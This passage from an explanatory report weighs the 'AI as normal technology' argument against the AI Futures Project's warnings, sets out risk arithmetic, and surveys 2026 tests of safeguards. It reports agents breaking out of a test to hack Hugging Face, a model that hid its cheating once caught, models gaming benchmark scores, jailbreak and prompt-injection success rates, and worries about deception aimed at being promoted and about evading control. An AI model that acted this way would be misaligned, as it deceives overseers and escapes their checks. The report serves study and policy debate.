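Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer much more historical evidence for optimism. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change work profoundly and worry that it will increase inequality, weaken the press and help authoritarian governments, so by "normal" they do not mean harmless. But they expect the transformation to take decades and think people can stay in control throughout without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

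Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society, which may require new laws or reorganised workplaces. A breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only invention. They think AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy it, so they see many points after invention at which people can step in.

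The optimists' standard example of how slowly new technology spreads is the electric motor. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

The delays are longer where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed a few hours to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took more than twenty years to develop because companies could not let them practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

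There are good reasons for this caution. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution in medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to be adopted slowly wherever the stakes are high. This part of their case does rest on existing protections.

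The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, even if hospitals and courts may be careful. After a 2025 update, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back. Doctors had also started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

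Narayanan and Kapoor dispute such figures in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors use AI, but it counted chores such as transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

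They are right that the number of users is weak evidence of what people use AI for. But their example of the "thinking" models shows that a barrier can disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the software began choosing the model automatically, and use of the "thinking" models rose dramatically without people having to learn anything new.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework fits doctors better than it fits AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects the companies themselves to be the decisive adopters, followed by governments and armed forces. The companies need no regulator's approval to use their newest model on their own research, and nobody is better at using it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. On AI companies, they reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a new drug still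 has to go through trials on people.

These outside limits are real, but they work better on useful products than on accidents. Nobody had adopted the agents that hacked Hugging Face as a product, and they did their damage before any hospital, bank or regulator could take precautions. The damage was repairable, so the incident doesn't refute the framework, but it does weaken the claim that society can concentrate on deployment and worry less about development.

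### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" obscures a step in the pessimists' argument. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have barely changed since prehistory, but modern tools have given people the power to alter the climate. The two accept that AI will go on becoming more capable indefinitely, but argue that humans would lose control only if capable systems first gained a lot of power and then used it against people. They would rather keep the systems from gaining that power than try to prevent its harmful use, as alignment researchers do.

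They also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most tasks. Chess rewards rapid calculation, but they think elections and wars depend so much on chance that skilled forecasters already predict them almost as well as possible. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say a test of persuasion in which people give a £20 bonus to charity would be weak evidence, because people often donate willingly.

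The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers have since found amateurs who forecast better than the pundits, and then ways to make teams of those amateurs better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this example supports their own view, because people improve by using new tools, including AI. They argue that the fair comparison is therefore between AI alone and people using AI.

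That comparison can make people look more in control than they are. Someone who just passes on an AI's answers will score exactly as well as the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, the human partner can hardly do better than that. Safety depends on whether people could recognise a bad answer and overrule it. AI could also be dangerous without being wiser than every human. The AI Futures Project points out that systems only as able as the brightest people would still work many times faster, and that their owners could copy them at will.

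In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI without alignment, through methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert someone when the system behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can stop it automatically. The principle of "least privilege" limits a program's access to what its task requires. In the 2025 guide they say that this kind of control does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They prefer it to having a person approve every decision an AI makes, since that person would soon approve decisions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

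They would take a similar approach to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browsers and well-trained staff have a better chance of stopping the fraud.

LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes fits this view well, since ordinary isolation, done properly, might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI got the isolation wrong despite being one of the richest and most experienced AI developers, and a technique protects people only if companies apply it in time.

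The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system buys enough time for humanity to survive. But it thinks the same methods would fail later. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that the attacker has limited resources and that your own tools, such as spam filters, won't work against you. Spy agencies can't assume either, so they check their employees' loyalty as well as locking their doors. For an AI more capable than its guards, the equivalent check is whether it is aligned.

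Narayanan and Kapoor respond that organisations promote AI systems much as they promote people. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it anything important to do. This would weed out clumsy systems, but not one that behaved well in order to be promoted, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem. They say developers already test for it and have the advantage of being able to look inside the system. How much that helps depends on research into reading a model's internal workings, so here they too are relying on a protection that is still to come.

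### Resilience and the asteroid

Since nobody can foresee all the harm AI will do, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies because, if most software depends on one model, a single flaw exposes all of it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. They admit that releasing models openly could make a superintelligence harder to contain, and they want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

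The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments react. It argues that cutting off a terrorist group's money would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. More broadly, it objects that resilience works only for failures people can recover from, and it fears that people will get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that such a failure is possible. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question.

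Astronomers could safely wait for better evidence about the asteroid because they had seven years to measure it. The AI Futures Project prefers the example of early March 2020, when some people still considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. By the time the evidence was conclusive, it was too late for the easiest precautions. So waiting for better evidence about a speculative risk can be reasonable, but only if the evidence is likely to arrive before the danger does.

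Narayanan and Kapoor describe institutions that exist now, but their confidence that these will be enough rests mostly on how they expect AI to develop. They say that their framework does not depend on AI progress stalling, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. But they also reject scenarios in which AI takes off suddenly. When they wrote the guide, they thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself without limit, while the AI Futures Project expected this within two to ten years. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. In a later joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not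 be normal technology.

### Repairing alignment as it fails

The case for improving alignment by trial and error relies more than the other arguments on protections already in use. The founders of Mechanize base it on OpenAI's record of releasing models and fixing their faults. A model can be imperfect, provided it is similar enough to the last one for the lessons to carry over and its mistakes are small enough to survive. On this view, it is partly good news when someone finds even alarming behaviour in a laboratory.

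The record so far partly supports this view. Claude Opus 4 rarely showed extreme behaviour by the time Anthropic released it, but it still did so more often than earlier models. Correcting each model therefore does not ensure that every generation is safer than the last.

Correction can also hide a fault instead of removing it. After a user caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating, for example, it kept cheating in less visible ways. A developer who penalises visible cheating may get a model that cheats less or one that conceals it better, and for a while the two will look the same. Aviation never had this problem, because inspecting turbine blades doesn't make their cracks harder to find. Trial and error with AI therefore needs tests that can distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that hides it, and those tests have to improve as the models do.

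Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, hopes for a more fundamental solution. He had been one of the most alarmed people in the field, but he told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He said this was because his research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks, which his non-profit, LawZero, is developing. However, he was describing a protection he expects to have later, and he spoke before the summer's incidents.

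Even a reliable way of correcting faults takes time. Suppose people need six months to find a serious fault, understand it and get a fix into general use. If AI is three years away from being able to cause an unrecoverable failure, they can do this six times. If AI takes over much of AI research and the same progress takes nine months, they can do it only once.

Optimists can answer that AI will speed up the repairs as well. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which found more security flaws in open-source software after adding language models to the tools that search for them. Defenders can also test their own systems before an attacker does. If finding and fixing faults speeds up as much as everything else, people keep all six rounds.

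Some defensive work will be harder to speed up because somebody has to install each repair, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence suggests that institutions are slow to do such things. They mention in their guide that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. A hospital that takes years to approve a risky AI tool may also take years to replace old software that an attacker could break into. Slow diffusion protects people only where it delays the danger at least as much as the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help defenders adopt AI sooner, which would shorten the delay, but governments would have to start well before the threat arrived.

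## Can both sides be right at once?

Many of the optimists' and pessimists' claims can be true together, because much of the pessimists' case is about what will happen if people don't act in time, as many optimists expect them to. Today's protections can also be adequate for current AI and too weak for later systems.

Stronger claims do conflict, since catastrophe can't be certain if protections will be enough to prevent it. The optimist and the pessimist could still both be too confident, because the outcome may depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

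"The present course" is ambiguous too. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Someone who expected disaster without such a deal, but also expected governments to make one, would be pessimistic about the present course and fairly hopeful about the future. An optimist who counts future treaties among the protections that people will add could make the same forecast.

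### When, how likely and how bad

We can more easily see which claims conflict once we know what period each one covers, how likely the speaker thinks the event is (from possible to certain), and how severe it would be (from incidents that people repair to human extinction). AI has already caused incidents, so agreeing that "AI will cause harm" doesn't make anyone a pessimist.

Two of the claims in the table below have not appeared earlier in this report. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides about the essay he wrote with Kapoor, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". In his November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

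| Claim | Period | Strength | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break out of a test and hack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Has happened | Incident |
| Hinton: a worldwide power cut or payments failure | 2026 or 2027 | Possible | Catastrophe, with recovery |
| Mowshowitz: humanity loses control of its future | 2027 | Possible but unlikely | Existential catastrophe |
| Huang: AI does not wipe out humanity | To 2030 | Almost assured | Extinction |
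| Narayanan: preparations are on track | Foreseeable future | Expected, with more work | Catastrophe |
| Hinton: AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | Possible (10–20%) | Extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence kills everyone | Whenever someone builds it with present methods | Assured | Extinction |

Few of these claims contradict each other. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say of what comes after it, "We do not know." They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about that later stage.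 The two pairs disagree about how soon it could arrive, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject any sudden takeoff.

Arguments go wrong when people change the severity of harm or the period they are discussing partway through. A pessimist may cite the Hugging Face attack as if it were a small-scale version of human extinction. An optimist may reply that engineers repaired the damage, as if that settled what would happen with a system nobody could switch off. The attack is some evidence about where AI is heading, but much stronger evidence about how well companies isolate their agents now.

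People can also agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still sound as if they disagree. If two people both put the chance at 20%, one may call it unlikely and the other intolerable. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no measurement of AI could settle that.

### Four people and ten years

Annual risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. To find the total over ten years, multiply together the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from one. If the annual risks are r₁, r₂ and so on:

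total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r₁₀)

Suppose Anna thinks the annual risk is 0.1% and will stay there, which makes her total risk for the decade about 1%. Ben agrees with her about this year but expects the risk to double every year, reaching 51.2% in the tenth. His total is about 72%. Anna is an optimist and Ben is a pessimist, although they agree about how dangerous AI is today.

Clara puts today's risk at 5% a year and expects it to stay constant, which gives about 40% over the decade. She disagrees with both of them about existing protections. Dan also puts today's risk at 5% a year but expects people to halve it every year. His total can never exceed 10%, because 5% plus 2.5% plus 1.25% and so on adds up to 10%.

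| Person | Risk this year | Later years | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | Constant | 0.5% | 1% |
| Ben | 0.1% | Doubles every year | 3% | 72% |
| Clara | 5% | Constant | 23% | 40% |
| Dan | 5% | Halves every year | 9% | 10% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Ben's risk couldn't double for another year, because it would pass 100% in the eleventh. But the example shows how much the comparison depends on the period. Over five years, Ben is less worried than Dan, who thinks things are getting better. A survey would therefore count Ben among the less worried people if it covered the next five years, and among the most worried if it covered the next ten.

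Ben could welcome every improvement in protections that Anna points to and still keep his forecast, because the annual risk depends on both how much danger AI creates and how much of it the protections stop. If the danger quadruples every year while protections become twice as effective, the risk still doubles.

Anna and Ben might also have different reasons for their 0.1%. Anna may think today's safeguards are good, while Ben may think they are poor but that today's AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe. They would then agree about the present danger but disagree about present protections. A quiet start to the decade would not settle which of them was right, because both expect one.

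Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, although at 0.1% a year the cumulative risk would take almost 700 years to reach 50%. Dan's risks fall too fast to make catastrophe certain, but risks that fall more slowly can still do so. For example, if the risk were 5% in the first year, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third and so on, the cumulative risk would eventually approach 100%, but it would be only about 23% after a century and would take more than half a million years to pass 50%.

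So a person who says catastrophe is certain within a few decades has to show that the risk will stay high or rise, and that nothing people do will bring it down quickly. Optimists have a similar problem over longer periods. Anna's 0.1% annual risk sounds reassuring over a decade, but it adds up to almost 10% over a century. To be optimistic about the whole century, she needs to expect the risk to fall.

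### A die with three hidden sides

Ben's 0.1% and Clara's 5% look equally exact, but neither percentage shows how much the person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts also report two other numbers. *Belief* is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. *Plausibility* is what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against the claim.

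Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%. All three hidden sides might have stars too, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If somebody insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw the other sides.

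Now suppose an optimist assumes that the hidden sides are blank and a pessimist assumes that they all have stars. The optimist will say 17% and the pessimist 67%, although both have read the same three sides correctly. In the AI dispute, existing systems are the sides already seen, and systems not yet built are the hidden ones. Studying today's chatbots more carefully can reduce this kind of disagreement only to the extent that later systems resemble them.

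Lohn writes each expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. He applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, 250 times as high.

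In principle, both groups could hold the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might be 49.95% certain that it won't happen and 50% ignorant, while the concerned group might be only 0.15% certain that it won't happen and 99.8% ignorant. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe, but disagree on the case against it and on how much is unknown. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is belief plus ignorance, would be about 50% for the sceptics and almost 100% for the concerned group.

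Nobody asked the two groups for these numbers, so Lohn shows only that agreement between them is mathematically possible. The groups' own statements suggest that their beliefs did differ. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent beings driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

The example also shows why some probabilities change so easily. In this version of the concerned group's view, the 25% rests on very little evidence of any kind. If new evidence raised their certainty of catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.1% and otherwise changed only their ignorance, the probability would jump to 40%. The 25% chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards doesn't change as easily, because we know what is in the pack.

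The difference matters when a government consults several people. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, with no evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief in it is 32%, with a plausibility of 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule for combining evidence gives a belief of about 4%. A minister who heard only "15%" and "20%" would not know which calculation to use. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

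These questions are worth asking, but the answers would still be guesses. Lohn concedes that different rules for combining them can give strange and conflicting results, and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and stop basing policy on such numbers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events, such as an insurer's record of car accidents, or an exact model, such as the rules of poker, and that the risk from AI has neither. In Lohn's terms, the risks Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative might have a belief of zero and still be plausible.

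### An essay by both camps

Some of the best-known people on each side have tried to write down what they agree on. In July 2025, CSET hosted a workshop that brought together Kapoor, *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, and computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days, the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They included Narayanan, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two more of the people behind *AI 2027*. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

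They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. When it automates part of AI research, other parts will limit the pace, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland add in a note that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the transition is long.

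Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in the essay that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. They don't expect it, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory just by making language models bigger. They think it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. They accept that if it did arrive that soon, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

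The two camps make the same forecast about AI tests but draw different conclusions from it. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would outscore the best humans on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are poor measures of real work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that there is a gap between test scores and real work but think it is smaller, and they treat some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

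Both camps also expected AI to keep failing at ordinary chores. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but would not book London by mistake, whereas an AI might get lost on the website and then lie about having finished. Yet they all thought AI would be at least as important as the internet.

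The most surprising agreement was that everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would still look basically the same early that year. The *AI 2027* writers only narrowly agreed. Their median dates for strong AGI (the year by which each thought it had a 50% chance of arriving) were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

The two camps may no longer agree about the next few years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz thinks the group has gone too far, but he puts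 the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not much under 50%. Such a system is not by definition strong AGI, but *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI does all the research.

### Where the agreement stops

The agreements about safety depend less on dates. Kapoor and colleagues all say that alignment is unsolved even for current systems, and that on the present trajectory AIs will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They want more alignment research, but they don't want anyone to rely on alignment as the last or only defence. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

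Both sides therefore agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine systems during and at the end of training. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and enough in-house experts for governments to follow what is happening. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

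Both sides fear that AI research could rapidly improve AI capabilities in secret, in which case nobody outside the company doing it could supervise the work or coordinate a response. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to an explosion of capability, but they agree that governments should watch for one.

As in their earlier exchange, the two camps disagree about what would control strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to help people manage AI as they deploy it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think solving alignment before then is extremely important.

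Different dates can reconcile most of the claims in the table, but not these two, because if somebody builds an unaligned strong AGI, the other controls will either hold or fail. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this conflict by placing strong AGI further off than anyone can plan for. But in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they also extend their argument about outside limits to AI that improves itself, which is a claim about future AI that the other camp thinks is false.

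The shared policies do not depend on who is right about this. A rule against letting AI run a power grid makes sense whether controls will always be needed or will work for only another three years. The *AI 2027* writers see the rule as temporary, however. They think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control.

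### Why the policies collide

Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for resilience, such as protecting the free press and building expertise in government, should help however AI develops. The conflict is over open models, more competition and having several regulators instead of one, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend them anyway. They doubt that the two sides can compromise, because one wants to concentrate control over AI and the other wants to spread it.

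The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years instead of racing in secret. The plan would take until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that people would use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, while keeping the whole process reversible. The economy would still grow very fast. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and argued that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

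AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several options for the United States alone, beginning with a mandatory, temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also wants a pause, until alignment and security are much better. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop before anyone builds superintelligence.

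Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions can create the danger they are meant to prevent. They mainly criticise *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people have powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open models. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. Criminals could ignore the licences. If only a few companies had advanced AI, only their employees could study its safety properly, and a single leak could defeat the policy.

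Narayanan and Kapoor also think this approach encourages developers to give AI more power. A company that doesn't trust its users may let the model decide which requests are dangerous. To do this well, the model needs more information about each user, perhaps including their web searches. It ends up with more data and more discretion, which is what they want to prevent. They also object on moral grounds, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

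The AI Futures Project's plan avoids some of these problems. It would leave several companies and countries in the field, and Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then "check the AI company's homework". But the objection about enforcement still applies, because a deal that lasts until 2040 has to hold for more than a decade as training gets cheaper, and someone has to be able to verify compliance.

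People who want a slowdown think resilience has a similar flaw. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so governments can't easily change course if it turns out to be dangerous. Spreading AI also puts it into more of the systems a hostile AI would try to control. Their main objection is that resilience does nothing to delay superintelligence. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

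Anna and Ben's example shows why this conflict is so hard to settle. Suppose a strict slowdown would stop the risk from doubling, but would concentrate so much power that it added a new catastrophic risk of 0.5% a year. Anna would expect the slowdown to raise the total risk over ten years from 1% to almost 6%, while Ben would expect it to lower the risk from 72% to the same level. They could agree about today's AI and disagree only about how fast the risk would grow without the slowdown, yet each could still think the other's proposal was reckless.

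Now suppose governments chose resilience instead and halved the risk in every year. Anna's total would fall to 0.5%, and she would be delighted. Ben's would still be 43%, because halving a risk that doubles every year only delays its growth by one year. He would want resilience too, but not as a substitute for slowing down.

One answer is to prepare now and slow down only if necessary, which is roughly the position of Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The piece responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the most advanced AI. Its recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the worst fears prove wrong. One reason it gives for acting early is that a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

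This would suit Anna very well, since she might never need to slow anything down. Whether it would suit Ben depends on how quickly governments could act. In his forecast, the annual risk doesn't pass 1% until the fifth year. If governments waited until then and took three years to negotiate a treaty, it would take effect in the eighth year, when the annual risk would already be almost 13%.

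## What protections exist now, and how well have they held?

This year's risk may be low because the protections work, or because AI is still too weak to do much damage. One way to tell is to see how well the protections hold when tested. In 2026, independent testers, government investigators and the AI agents themselves all tested them.

The protections come in four layers. Technical safeguards are built into or around an AI model. Developers' own rules govern which models they train and release. Laws and outside evaluators keep a check on the developers. The fourth layer is obstacles in the world, such as laboratory skills that take years to learn and people who notice that something is wrong.

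*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025. By then, developers were combining safeguards in this way, according to an update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

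### Holes that line up

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts, and each one's misses have nothing to do with the others'. The share of attempts that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose the three safeguards share a weakness that causes half of each one's misses, so 5% of attempts defeat all of them. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts when tested alone, but slightly more than 5% now get through all three, about fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, but one that missed 10% of attempts for unrelated reasons would cut the share that gets through to about 0.5%.

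Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and bans them first. An attacker who finds a shared flaw may succeed every time.

Different layers of protection could realistically share flaws. Developers typically use one advanced AI model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two similar models may miss the same things. People can also weaken several layers with one bad assumption, as AISI itself did in July.

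### Refusals and filters

Some technical safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers can remove hazardous material from its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters to catch what it fails to refuse. Other safeguards, such as sandboxes, monitors and human approval of important steps, limit what an agent does on its own.

All of these have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out, for example, that people who supervise AI tend to trust it too much, and that a sandboxed agent can't do jobs that require acting directly in the world.

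Testers check refusals and filters by attacking them. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though some had become much harder to find. AISI tried to get answers about the misuse of biology from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one, and a novice would probably need far longer.

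AISI found that more capable models were not much harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into defending the model, and developers had put most of that work into preventing biological misuse.

Tests in 2026 found the same unevenness. In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of making four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be made to help for under $300 each, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attempts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use. Companies with weaker protections could therefore improve a good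 deal without new research, but until they do, attackers can choose the least protected model.

In November the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a covert test of the four most widely used chatbots. It tested two with a bombing scenario and the other two with an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced a plan that GAO considered viable, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

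GAO's result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's. GAO tested the consumer versions available in the spring, not the models that held up in July, and neither of its scenarios involved biology. Someone with a plan would also still have to get the materials and avoid the police to carry out an attack. But the test shows that an initial refusal is weak evidence of safety, since a persistent user can often get past it.

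Agents also need protection from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing independent tests of this in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

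A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a higher score instead of doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, the highest rate in the published comparison, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Yet a different Google model was the best at resisting hidden instructions.

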